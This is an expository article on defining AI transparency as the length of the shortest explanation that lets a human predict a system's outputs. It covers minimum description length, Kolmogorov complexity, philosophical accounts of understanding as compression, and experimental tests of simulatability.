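# Defining transparency as the length of the explanation a human needs to predict a system

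## What the definition says and how length is counted

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the degree to which people can understand how a system works. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Under one family of proposals, a system is transparent to the degree that a short explanation lets a person predict what it does. By this standard, a system that a person can predict after reading one sentence is very transparent, and one that requires reading a book is less so. A system is opaque if a person can predict its answers only by looking them up in a complete list. The definition has no single author, and philosophers, information theorists and AI researchers specify its parts differently.

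The systems at issue are mostly trained neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a loan application in numerical form, combines it with the parameters through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output, such as a label or a score. A training procedure sets the parameters by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs fit a body of examples. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that Newton's law of gravity is also a function with a parameter, and that the two differ mainly in size. Newton's law has one free parameter, and its form alone is enough for a physicist to predict closed orbits. A large network has billions of parameters, and a person who has the file can inspect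 each one but will learn almost nothing about how the network will treat a new input.

People who choose between systems, or are responsible for them, want to compare how transparent they are. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recalls a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that lowered their risk. Someone who could foresee the model's predictions for asthma patients would have caught this in advance. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He therefore rejects the common practice of calling linear models and decision trees transparent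 and neural networks opaque. Since model type can't settle which system is more transparent, the comparison requires some quantity.

### The formula

The explanation length of a target system M is the size of the smallest explanation with which a given reader predicts M accurately enough:

L(M) = min { |E| : Pr[ H(E, x, t) ≠ M(x) ] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D }

M(x) is the target system's output for the input x. E is an explanation, which may be a text, a diagram or a program, and |E| is its size in bits. H is a reader with certain background knowledge, and H(E, x, t) is the reader's prediction of M(x), given E and time t. D is the distribution of inputs, which sets how often each input appears in the test. The number ε is the largest share of wrong predictions the tester will accept. The formula takes the shortest explanation that keeps the reader's errors within ε.

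For example, suppose a system receives eight binary digits and answers yes when an odd number of them are ones. It answers yes to 10110000 and no to 10010000. Let E be the sentence "yes if the number of ones is odd". Let the reader be an adult who knows English, t be ten seconds, D contain all 256 possible inputs equally often, and ε be zero. A careful reader given E passes the test.

How transparent a system is depends on H, t, D and ε, so a claim about its transparency must specify all four. For the same system, a child who doesn't know the word "odd" needs a longer explanation, which describes pairing off the 1s and checking whether one is left over. With only half a second per input, the reader can't count the 1s reliably, so the sentence doesn't help. If D contains only inputs with a single 1, the right answer is always yes, and "always yes" is a sufficient explanation. If ε is one half,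 the reader needs no explanation, because guessing is already accurate enough.

Exact agreement is too strict a test when the outputs are numbers or passages of text. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) instead measures the distance between the predicted and actual outputs. The tester can average this distance over D or take the worst case over all inputs. Rao recommends the worst case for safety-critical uses, where a low average can hide a rare but disastrous error.

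Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat shortness as necessary for an interpretable explanation, since people can read and remember only so much, but not as sufficient. A compressed computer file is short, but no one can read it. The formula includes the reader, H, to rule out such a file, which doesn't count as an explanation because H can't use it to predict the system.

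### Bits, codes and tables

A bit is one binary digit, enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question. A code gives each item in a collection its own string of bits, and the item's description length is the number of bits in that string. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, begins with the simplest code, which gives each item a number written in binary. For N items, each number takes log₂ N bits, rounded up, so two bits are enough to identify one of four items and eight bits are enough for one of 256.

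Items that come up often can have shorter strings if the others have longer ones. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a race between eight horses in which the favourite wins half the time and each of four outsiders wins one race in 64. A plain numbering uses three bits for every result. A code with a one-bit string for the favourite and six-bit strings for the outsiders uses two bits on average. In a code whose strings a person can read one after another without separators, no string may be the beginning of another, which limits the number of short strings. At most two items can have one-bit strings, and at most four can have strings of two bits or fewer.

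The odd-ones system has at least two obvious descriptions. One is a table of its answers, with the inputs in numerical order and one bit for each. With eight digits there are 256 inputs, so the table takes 256 bits. The other is the sentence stating the rule, which has 32 characters and also takes 256 bits at the usual eight bits per character. With sixteen digits there are 65,536 inputs, so the table grows to 65,536 bits, but the sentence stays the same length because nothing in it depends on the number of digits.

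A neural network that computes the same answers also has a description length. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain (2026)* gives the usual count, the number of parameters times the bits each one occupies. A standard network for the eight-digit task, with eight intermediate units, has 81 parameters of 32 bits each, or 2,592 bits in total, ten times the length of the table. This count is an upper bound on the description length of what a network does, and it can be far above the actual length.

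The length of the sentence also depends on the code. If the code leaves out capitals, digits and punctuation, each letter or space needs only five bits, and the sentence takes 160. If writer and reader share a numbered list of 1,024 common words, each word takes ten bits and the eight-word sentence takes 80. They could even agree that the single digit 1 stands for the whole rule. Grünwald excludes this last option by requiring that the code be chosen before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, any system would have a one-bit explanation. The requirement still leaves a limited choice of codes, so comparisons between systems make sense only within one code.

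### Rules with exceptions

Trained networks rarely follow a tidy rule everywhere. Suppose that the eight-digit system gives the wrong answer, by the odd-ones rule, on five of its 256 inputs. The sentence is now slightly false. One can still use it by adding a list of corrections, and the total cost is then

L(rule) + L(data given rule)

where the data are the system's actual answers. This is a two-part code. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, recommends the rule that makes the sum smallest. Grünwald's standard illustration is a curve fitted to scattered points. A straight line is cheap to describe and leaves large errors to write down; a curve that bends through every point leaves no errors and costs a great deal to describe. The smallest sum usually lies somewhere between.

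There are 8,809,549,056 ways to choose the five exceptions from 256 inputs, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 33, so locating them takes about 33 bits. Naming them one by one at eight bits each would take 40 bits, but that list would also record their order, which nobody needs. The corrections need no extra bits, because if the rule gives yes for a listed input, the answer is no. The reader must also learn that there are five exceptions, which takes about six more bits in a simple code for whole numbers that Grünwald describes. Not counting those six bits, the rule with its exceptions takes 256 + 33 = 289 bits.

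That is longer than the table, so for a nearly regular system of this size, at eight bits per character, the shortest exact description is the list of its answers. In larger systems, a rule with a list of exceptions can be much shorter than the table. The sixteen-digit system has 65,536 inputs, and its table takes 65,536 bits. The rule and its five exceptions take 329 bits, 73 of which locate the exceptions.

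A system whose 256 answers came from coin tosses almost certainly has no short description. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible tables for eight-digit inputs, and at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them can have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, because there are too few short strings to describe more. Grünwald shows more generally that the chance that a code chosen in advance shortens a random string by more than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. For nearly every such system, the shortest exact explanation is therefore about as long as the table. The odd-ones system belongs to the tiny minority that have short descriptions.

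### A curve of length against accuracy

When the reader, the time and the inputs are fixed, the explanation length still depends on ε, so we can plot length against ε as a curve. Some points on or near the curve are easy to work out for two sixteen-digit systems, one that follows the odd-ones rule with five exceptions and one that gives random answers.

| System | Explanation | Bits | Wrong predictions |
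|---|---|---|---|
| Odd ones, five exceptions | none, the reader guesses | 0 | 50% |
| | the sentence | 256 | 0.008% |
| | the sentence and the exceptions | 329 | 0% |
| Random answers | none, the reader guesses | 0 | 50% |
| | the first 256 table entries | 256 | 49.8% |
| | half of the table | 32,768 | 25% |
| | three quarters of the table | 49,152 | 12.5% |
| | the whole table | 65,536 | 0% |

Knowing part of the rule for the odd-ones system doesn't help, since a reader who has seen fifteen of the sixteen digits still has even odds of being right. A single sentence stating the whole rule removes almost all the error. For the random system, each further bit improves accuracy a little, all the way to the end.

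Rao's paper contains the closest published counterpart to this curve. For a system f, Rao defines the explanation complexity κ(δ) as the smallest complexity of any function that stays within error δ of f, and proves that κ(δ) never rises as δ grows. A companion function gives the smallest error attainable at a given complexity. Each function can be derived from the other, so a tester may fix the length and read off the accuracy, or fix the accuracy and read off the length. Rao also states that, for almost every random yes-or-no function, an explanation must be nearly as long as the whole table to get fewer than a quarter of the inputs wrong. The table above shows that this is too strong, because listing three quarters of the entries and guessing the rest brings the error down to an eighth. The counting argument in Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's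 length, which is enough to separate random functions from regular ones.

The curves of different systems may vary widely in shape, as curves do in a related setting where the task is to describe a string of data by a set that contains it. For that setting, Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that every shape occurs, within some obvious constraints. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* extends the approach to approximate descriptions under other measures of error, where the curves of different objects again take many shapes.

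Curves of different shapes can cross, so which of two systems is more transparent can depend on the choice of ε. For example, a sixteen-digit system might answer yes when the first digit is one, except on a random twentieth of its inputs, where it does the opposite. "Yes if the first digit is one" has 29 characters and takes 232 bits. A tester who accepts 5 percent error would find this system a little more transparent than the odd-ones system, whose sentence takes 256 bits. A tester who accepts no error would find it far less transparent, because its exceptions take nearly 19,000 bits to locate.

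Some current measures record only part of the curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, defines an explanation's utility as the reader's chance of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the chance without it. The odd-ones sentence scores almost exactly one half. In the sixteen-digit case, the complete table would score the same despite being 256 times as long, because the score does not include length.

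### Kolmogorov complexity

Characters, word lists and tables are somewhat arbitrary ways to measure length. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, uses computer programs instead. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Ten thousand bits that repeat 0001 have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them. For a record of ten thousand coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly contains the whole string.

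The choice of programming language affects K by a limited amount. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so a program in language A becomes a program in language B when it is preceded by an interpreter for A written in B. The two complexities of a string therefore differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters, which is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for long strings but can dominate the result for short ones, as Grünwald warns. An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible beside a table for thirty-digit inputs, which has over a billion entries. But it is many times larger than the 256 bits in the eight-digit example, so Kolmogorov complexity gives no definite answer about whether that table or that sentence is shorter.

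Rao uses K for the length of explanations and proves that an explanation with no errors has length exactly K(f), the complexity of the system, so no perfect explanation can be shorter than the shortest program that computes f. The network's file may be much longer than that program. The odd-ones network takes 2,592 bits as a list of parameters, and the function it computes has a far shorter description for any large number of digits.

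Kolmogorov complexity also puts no limit on running time, which makes it an awkward stand-in for a human reader. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs that expand a short secret key into a long string. The string has low complexity, but if the generator is good, an observer without the key can't tell the string from coin tosses in any realistic amount of computing time. This is one reason t appears in the formula.

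No program can compute K for every string. The proof is based on a paradox about the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which has nineteen syllables and so describes the number in fewer syllables than should be possible. Bédard turns this into mathematics by supposing that some program did compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order, use the first program to find the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program contains the first program and some instructions, which have a fixed length, plus the number one million, which takes about 41 bits. If the fixed part is shorter than roughly a million bits, a program of less than a million bits has printed a string that supposedly has no such program. If the fixed part is longer, a larger threshold gives the same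 contradiction, because the threshold grows much faster than the number of bits needed to write it down. The first program therefore cannot exist.

*A Geometric Coding Theorem (2026)* notes that one can still approach K from above. To do this, one runs all programs in parallel and keeps the shortest found so far that prints x and stops. Its length never increases as the search continues, but there is no general way to tell when the search is over, because a shorter program may still be running and we may not be able to determine whether it will ever stop.

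Explanations of neural networks have a milder form of this asymmetry. A working explanation proves that the explanation length is at most its own size. The odd-ones sentence sets a limit of 256 bits, and "odd number of ones", which would do for most readers, lowers it to 144. Showing that nothing shorter works is much harder. The time limit t removes the problem of programs that run forever, and a tester could in principle try every text up to a given size on the same reader. But there are about 2¹⁴⁴ strings shorter than 144 bits, and what the reader learns from earlier ones can affect how they do on later ones. Grünwald's practical remedy is to restrict the code, for example to polynomials, until the shortest description becomes computable. Regularities outside the restricted code then go unnoticed, so the system looks more complicated than it is.

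### Where the idea appears

Published versions of the definition differ mainly in which symbols they fix and which they drop. Lipton defines simulatability as a person's ability to take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. In this version, the model is its own explanation, and the main constraint is the time t. Mechanistic transparency, which AI alignment researchers have discussed since 2018, requires readable pseudocode that ultimately breaks down into pieces small enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour. Rao replaces the person with a limit on complexity.

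Rao's ceiling is a limit on description length, and two papers from 2026 also tie interpretability to description length. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler liken interpretability to the Kolmogorov complexity of a model, but add that users decide for themselves what they can interpret. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the two-part code, with the explanation as the rule and the length of the corrections to it as the second part. In ordinary statistics the data are noisy and one minimises the sum of the two parts, but they separate the parts because a network's owner can compute its output for any input exactly. They fix a limit on how far the explanation may depart from the network and look for the shortest explanation within that limit, which correspond to the ε and the minimum in the formula above.

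Their limit applies to the network's components as well as to its outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters (2026)* observes that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions, but of different things. Some shorten the description of a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Others, including the method in that paper, shorten the description of the parameters that matter for that input. The paper treats both as substitutes for a short description of the computation itself. The formula in this section uses only M's outputs, not its activations, parameters or computation.

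## Whether understanding something means compressing it

The definition treats a system as transparent when a reader can predict it from a short explanation, measured in bits. People usually want transparency to understand a system, so the definition depends on a link between short explanations and understanding. Philosophers of science defended such a link, mostly with examples from physics, decades before anyone applied it to neural networks.

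### Explaining more with less

Carl Hempel's account of explanation, the leading one in the mid-twentieth century, holds that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws of nature and particular circumstances, which shows that the fact was to be expected. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objected that expecting something is different from understanding it. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can derive from it the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If they could derive nothing else, they would only have exchanged one unexplained fact for another. But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases, the orbits of the planets and the motion of falling bodies. Scientists once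 had to accept these facts separately. Now they all follow from the laws of mechanics, and for Friedman this reduction in the number of independent facts is the essence of scientific explanation.

The proposal requires a way to count laws. Otherwise, anyone could join the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counts the joined law as at least four, because scientists can have grounds for accepting each part that are not grounds for accepting the whole. One can also split Newton's laws into some consequence P and the statement "if P, then Newton's laws". But the only reason to accept that statement may be that it follows from Newton's laws, so the split doesn't count.

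Philip Kitcher found technical faults in this way of counting, and from 1981 on he counted patterns of argument instead. Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, describes a pattern as an argument with blanks, instructions for filling them, and a note of which lines follow from which. For example, "organisms with two copies of the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "organisms with two copies of A develop P", where A is a variant of a gene and P is a trait. A set of patterns unifies more when it yields more conclusions from fewer patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they restrict which arguments can fit them. Otherwise, a single pattern that fits any argument would unify the most. Kitcher doesn't say how to trade conclusions, patterns and stringency against one another, and allows that the best set may sometimes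 be indeterminate.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, applies the idea to what a person has in mind. Just before a logic exam, a student may have memorized a 20- or 30-step derivation that the teacher can't recite. The teacher can rebuild it from some basic facts, rules and rules of thumb they remember. Wilkenfeld claims that understanding means being in the teacher's state.

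Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. The object can be anything, such as a proof, a painting, an event or a person. To understand it, someone must have the representation, a mental process for unpacking it, and some idea of which information is relevant. He measures the representation's size with the two-part code of minimum description length.

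The context determines what kind of information counts and how high the standard for understanding is. Someone who can list the fonts in a logic textbook knows something connected with logic, but not what a logic exam tests. A person who understands logic well enough to teach it might not count as understanding it when competing for a job with Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians. Wilkenfeld also requires accuracy, but would drop this requirement if, as some philosophers think, false theories can give understanding.

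His historical example is Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Most of the ideas in it had been around for years, but Smith redescribed them so that a few principles of supply and demand could generate many facts. A person who remembers those principles can say what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, with very little knowledge of how the economy is organised.

Wilkenfeld's reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

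1. A person understands something when they can regenerate the information about it that they need.
2. People can hold only so much in mind, so what they hold must be smaller than what they regenerate.
3. Someone who regenerates more from the same store, or as much from a smaller one, understands better.
4. Once the context and the demand for accuracy are fixed, nothing else affects how well a person understands.

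Therefore, the degree of understanding is the degree of compression.

### Regenerating information

A child can memorise that the length of a pole's shadow is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With a calculator, the child can then get the right length for any pole at any hour without knowing why the formula works. If regenerating information is enough for understanding, this child counts as understanding shadows.

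Wilkenfeld discusses a different kind of memoriser, a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof that a system of logic was sound. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician could have rebuilt the proof from the rules of the system and a general method. The student had memorised about as much as he could produce, so he had compressed nothing and, under the definition, rightly doesn't count as understanding the proof. The child has compressed a great deal, so Wilkenfeld has to appeal to context instead. The child's formula doesn't cover shadows on a slope or under two lamps, while someone who pictures light travelling in straight lines can work out those cases and the formula too. But in a context where only shadows on flat ground matter, Wilkenfeld has to grant that the child understands at least as well as a physicist.

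A representation can also be so compact that it is hard to understand. Logicians can build every logical connective, such as "and" or "if", from a single one called the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued against unification accounts on the grounds that systems based on the stroke are more unified than ordinary ones but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld answers that most people can only memorise such a system by brute force, so for them it compresses nothing. The transparency formula rules out such cases by including the reader, H.

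### When more detail helps

Some explanations improve by getting longer. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but one might think that really understanding it requires relating it to the curvature of space-time. Physicists deepened their understanding of heat when they moved from the laws of thermodynamics to the statistics of large numbers of molecules. These cases seem to count against the premise that people understand things by holding a short description of them in mind.

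Wilkenfeld replies that people who understand heat don't have all of statistical mechanics in mind, only a summary of how it works and a way to recover details when they need them. He supports this with a dilemma. The smallest mental state that is enough for understanding a complicated thing either fits in a person's mind or does not. If it fits, it is simpler than the thing. If it doesn't, the person cannot be in that state, so it can't be what we mean by saying they understand.

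Wilkenfeld points out that people with exceptional memories can store the same information both in full and in compressed form, even though they might seem to have no need to compress it. For example, he knows the multiplication table by heart and can also derive it by repeated addition, as his daughter does while learning it.

The dilemma shows that a person's mental representation of something they understand is simpler than the thing itself. It doesn't show that storing less information is better than storing more, and in the heat example storing more is better because the person can work out more from it.

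### Comparing people who know different amounts

The premise about getting more from less doesn't rank two people's understanding when one of them both stores more information and can work out more from it. In Wilkenfeld's example, his six-year-old daughter knows that he is late because a meeting ran long. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, understands better because she can also work out what might have dragged on and how he felt. But she stores more too, because she remembers other meetings.

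At one point Wilkenfeld compares people by the ratio of the information they can regenerate to the information they store, which would rank everyone's understanding. But this ratio can rank a beginner above an expert. A beginner who regenerates 10,000 bits from 100 has twice the ratio of an expert who regenerates 50,000 bits from 1,000, even though the beginner can answer only a fifth as much. The transparency formula avoids this problem because the reader must always regenerate the system's outputs to within ε, and only the length of the explanation varies.

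Even with the output fixed, the shortest representation may be a bad one. Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. One could reproduce them exactly by storing either the quadratic and 22 errors or a tenth-degree polynomial that also fits the noise. He concedes that the polynomial is better to store and that it gives more understanding to someone interested only in those points. The quadratic is better for anyone who also wants to predict new points. Similarly, a short explanation of a neural network may work only for the inputs in D.

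### Compressed graphs

In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell (2023) proposes that what a person has in mind when they understand something is structured as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The links can stand for causes, logical relations or positions in space. He borrows an example from Georgi Gardiner, in which two robots have the same facts about a subject but only one also stores how the facts are connected. Gardiner argues that that robot's state is more valuable.

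A graph can be compressed into a summary and a list of corrections. Suppose four towns, a, b, c and d, have roads between a and b, b and c, a and c, and c and d. A full list of the roads has four entries. The description "every town has a road to every other, except a–d and b–d" has only three parts, one general statement and two corrections. The saving is small here but can be large with thousands of towns. Morales Carbonell takes this scheme from computer science and notes that it closely matches minimum description length.

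In his model, the graph in a person's mind is already a compressed version of the structure it represents, and the person may then compress it further. Nobody can say exactly how much the first compression loses, because nobody has a complete representation of the world to compare the graph with. Neural networks are unusual because their owners have a file containing the complete network.

Morales Carbonell accepts that compression contributes to understanding, but not that more compression is always better. A table with a cell for every pair of a thousand towns has a million cells, but a reader can check a single cell to see whether a road connects two towns. If there are few roads, a list of each town's neighbours is far shorter, but the reader has to search it to answer the same question. A less compressed graph can therefore be better for some tasks. He also suggests that a person may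 understand better because the graph has more connections, whatever its size. The time limit t in the transparency formula accounts for the time spent searching, but the formula doesn't reward connections that don't help the reader predict.

### The flagpole and the barometer

The premise that nothing else matters faces two well-known problems. The first is that the laws of light let us derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, but also the height from the shadow. If the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, for example, we can derive a shadow of about 17.3 metres from a height of ten metres, or the reverse. Kitcher recounts that Sylvain Bromberger made cases like this prominent in the 1960s as an objection to Hempel. Both derivations fit Hempel's account, but the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. The derivations are also equally short and equally accurate,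 so compression can't distinguish them either.

The view that understanding means compressing handles a related puzzle better. A magician casts a spell on some salt, the salt dissolves in water, and someone explains this by a law that all hexed salt dissolves in water. Dropping the word "hexed" gives a shorter law that covers more salt.

Kitcher holds that unification can solve the flagpole problem too, because it involves judging a whole stock of explanations at once. His criteria could rule out explaining heights by shadows. People already explain the heights of poles, trees and towers by how someone built them or how they grew. Deriving heights from shadows as well would add a pattern without yielding any new heights, and that pattern couldn't replace the existing one, because things in the dark have heights but no shadows. This answer depends on having a large body of knowledge to unify,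 which a reader who wants to predict one system may lack.

Wilkenfeld separates understanding an event from explaining why it happened. He argues that in some contexts we understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly through its effect, the First World War. Wilkenfeld himself remembered only that the archduke's killing set off the war, and from this he correctly inferred that the assassins were foreigners and the victim was important. He is willing to grant that only causes can explain why something happened. A flagpole's shadow could then help someone understand the flagpole without explaining its height.

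The other problem comes from causal accounts of explanation. Stephen Grimm, drawing on James Woodward's work on causation, argues that to understand a system is to be able to anticipate how changes in one part would affect the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen. A short rule can predict well without helping anyone anticipate the effects of a change. Falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings storms, so "low reading, storm soon" predicts well. But the rule would wrongly predict a storm if someone pushed the needle down by hand.

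Wilkenfeld replies that knowing causes is usually a good way to compress information, because one general connection replaces a long list of particular cases. He adds that people also understand mathematical proofs, which involve no causes, so causal understanding is only one kind of understanding. Both points are sound, but neither answers the barometer example. For someone who only watches the instrument, the rule about readings is shorter than the explanation involving air pressure and predicts equally well. The longer explanation is better only if the person also needs to know what would happen if someone interfered. That need comes from the context, so compression alone gives no reason to prefer causal explanations. The transparency formula gives none either, unless D includes cases where the rule and the causal explanation lead to different predictions.

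### Explaining, understanding and predicting

The definition of transparency combines three things that can occur separately: having an explanation, understanding, and being able to predict. A person who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides has an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard argues that this person lacks understanding until they see how the cause produces the effect.

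We can predict something without explaining or understanding it. Friedman mentions Koplik spots, small marks inside the mouth that let a doctor predict measles without explaining why the patient has it. We can also explain something that we couldn't have predicted. Kitcher discusses the example of a mayor who develops paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. Syphilis seems to explain the mayor's illness, but nobody could have predicted it, since few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. Understanding doesn't always require the ability to make exact predictions either. Wilkenfeld notes that we would still say a scientist understands a phenomenon if the computer that does the calculations has just frozen.

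The transparency formula has symbols for the explanation and the reader's errors, but not for understanding. People's reports of their own understanding would be a poor substitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people wrongly believe they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward.

If Wilkenfeld is right, the formula measures a kind of understanding whenever the information people need is the system's outputs. His definition lets us compare how well different people understand one object, whereas the formula lets us compare how transparent different systems are to one reader. Someone who rejects his thesis can still use the formula to measure how much a person must read to predict a system. The formula does not measure explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the steps in the explanation match the system's own steps.

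### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for causal explanations of what happens inside neural networks, have begun to borrow from this literature. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites Wilkenfeld for the close link between compression and comprehension, but it treats simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Its list of virtues draws on Hempel, Thomas Kuhn, Karl Popper, David Deutsch and Bayesian accounts of explanation.

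They test the list on a trace of every step in a network's calculation for an input. The trace is correct in every detail, but a person learns almost nothing from it.

| Virtue | What it requires of an explanation | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | fits the data already observed | yes |
| Falsifiability | makes predictions that a test could refute | yes |
| Causal mechanism | gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect | yes |
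| Simplicity | is short, or assumes little | no |
| Co-explanation | accounts for several observations together | no |
| Fruitfulness | predicts data that were not available to its author | no |
| Hardness to vary | gets worse under small changes | no |
| Lawfulness | appeals to general principles | no |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that any valid explanation in their field must be falsifiable and give a causal mechanism. To choose between valid explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary.

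Some of the other virtues turn out to be partly about compression. An explanation E is hard to vary, in their definition, if no small change to it raises the quantity

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given E, and k(E) is the complexity of E. With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, this is the length of a two-part code with a minus sign in front. The explanation is therefore hard to vary when no small change to it would shorten the code.

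Co-explanation also saves bits. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time, and the explanation is that one switch controls both. The probability that both are on is then one half, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities gives one quarter. The first probability is twice the second, and the base-2 logarithm of two is one, so describing the lamps together saves one bit.

Fruitfulness doesn't reduce to length, because it depends on data that nobody has seen yet. Neither does the demand for a causal mechanism, as the barometer shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation assumes, its description length and its Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of measure matters for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Researchers usually judge their simplicity by how few features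 are active at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length instead, which gave them a principled way to choose the total number of features and kept them from splitting features needlessly.

People who undervalue simplicity can end up believing conspiracy theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an analysis by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who observe that such theories connect many facts and explain anomalies that the official story leaves out. But the theories rely on ad hoc assumptions about who is hiding what, which make them long.

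A short explanation can also fail if a reader has to unpack all of it to use any part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suggest a further virtue, local decodability, which means that a reader can find and use one part of an explanation without working through the rest.

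## Prediction as the test of an explanation

Under the transparency formula, an explanation counts only if the reader can use it to predict the system with few enough errors, however well they feel they understand the system. Testers can check this by giving people the explanation and comparing their predictions with the system's outputs. Most published tests measure how accurately people predict with a single explanation. Each test therefore covers only one explanation length, and another explanation of the same length may allow more accurate predictions.

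### Two versions of simulatability

A model is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense only if a person can work out its output by stepping through its calculation. Lipton distinguishes two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output.

The size of an explanation and the work needed to make a prediction from it can differ greatly. A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, and each answer determines the next question. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten. A person with the tree on paper can quickly work out any single output, but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Conversely, a one-line rule can tell the reader to repeat some arithmetic a million times. In the transparency formula, |E| measures the size and t limits the work.

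Lipton doesn't say how much time is reasonable, but suggests that human cognition is so limited that people's estimates could differ by only several orders of magnitude, which is still a factor of a thousand or more.

Experimenters usually use "simulatable" more broadly. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs with the help of any kind of explanation.

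### Forward and counterfactual prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks for testing explanations. In forward prediction, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In the counterfactual task, the person also sees the output and looks for a change to the input that would change the output. Hase and Bansal use a version that is easier to run on a large scale. The researchers change the input themselves, and the person predicts the new output. For example, if a bank's system refuses a loan and the explanation mentions the applicant's low income, the person predicts the decision for the same applicant with a higher income.

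Counterfactual tests can separate explanations that agree on ordinary inputs, as the two explanations of the barometer do when nobody touches the needle.

The changes can't go too far, or they will test the reader's knowledge of the model's other beliefs, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In an example they take from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the model would presumably compare weights again, but a reader can't predict its answer without knowing what it believes a dollar bill weighs.

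Chen and colleagues let readers say that they can't tell what the system will do. They judge an explanation by its precision, meaning whether the predictions readers draw from it are correct, and its generality, meaning whether it applies to many inputs. Precision alone would favour an explanation that covers one rare case perfectly. Hase and Bansal avoid this problem by making people predict every output.

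### What people can predict without an explanation

Suppose a system labels photographs of cats and dogs and is right 95 percent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about how it works can predict its labels with 95 percent accuracy by naming the animal in each photograph. If people who have read an explanation also reach 95 percent, the explanation hasn't helped them. Testers therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation and subtract. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

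without: P(x, y, x′)

with: P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the reader, x is the original input, y is the system's output for it, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. Only e differs between the two, so a difference in accuracy measures its effect.

As another control, Hase and Bansal choose test inputs so that the system is right on half of them. A reader who always gives the correct label then scores only 50 percent.

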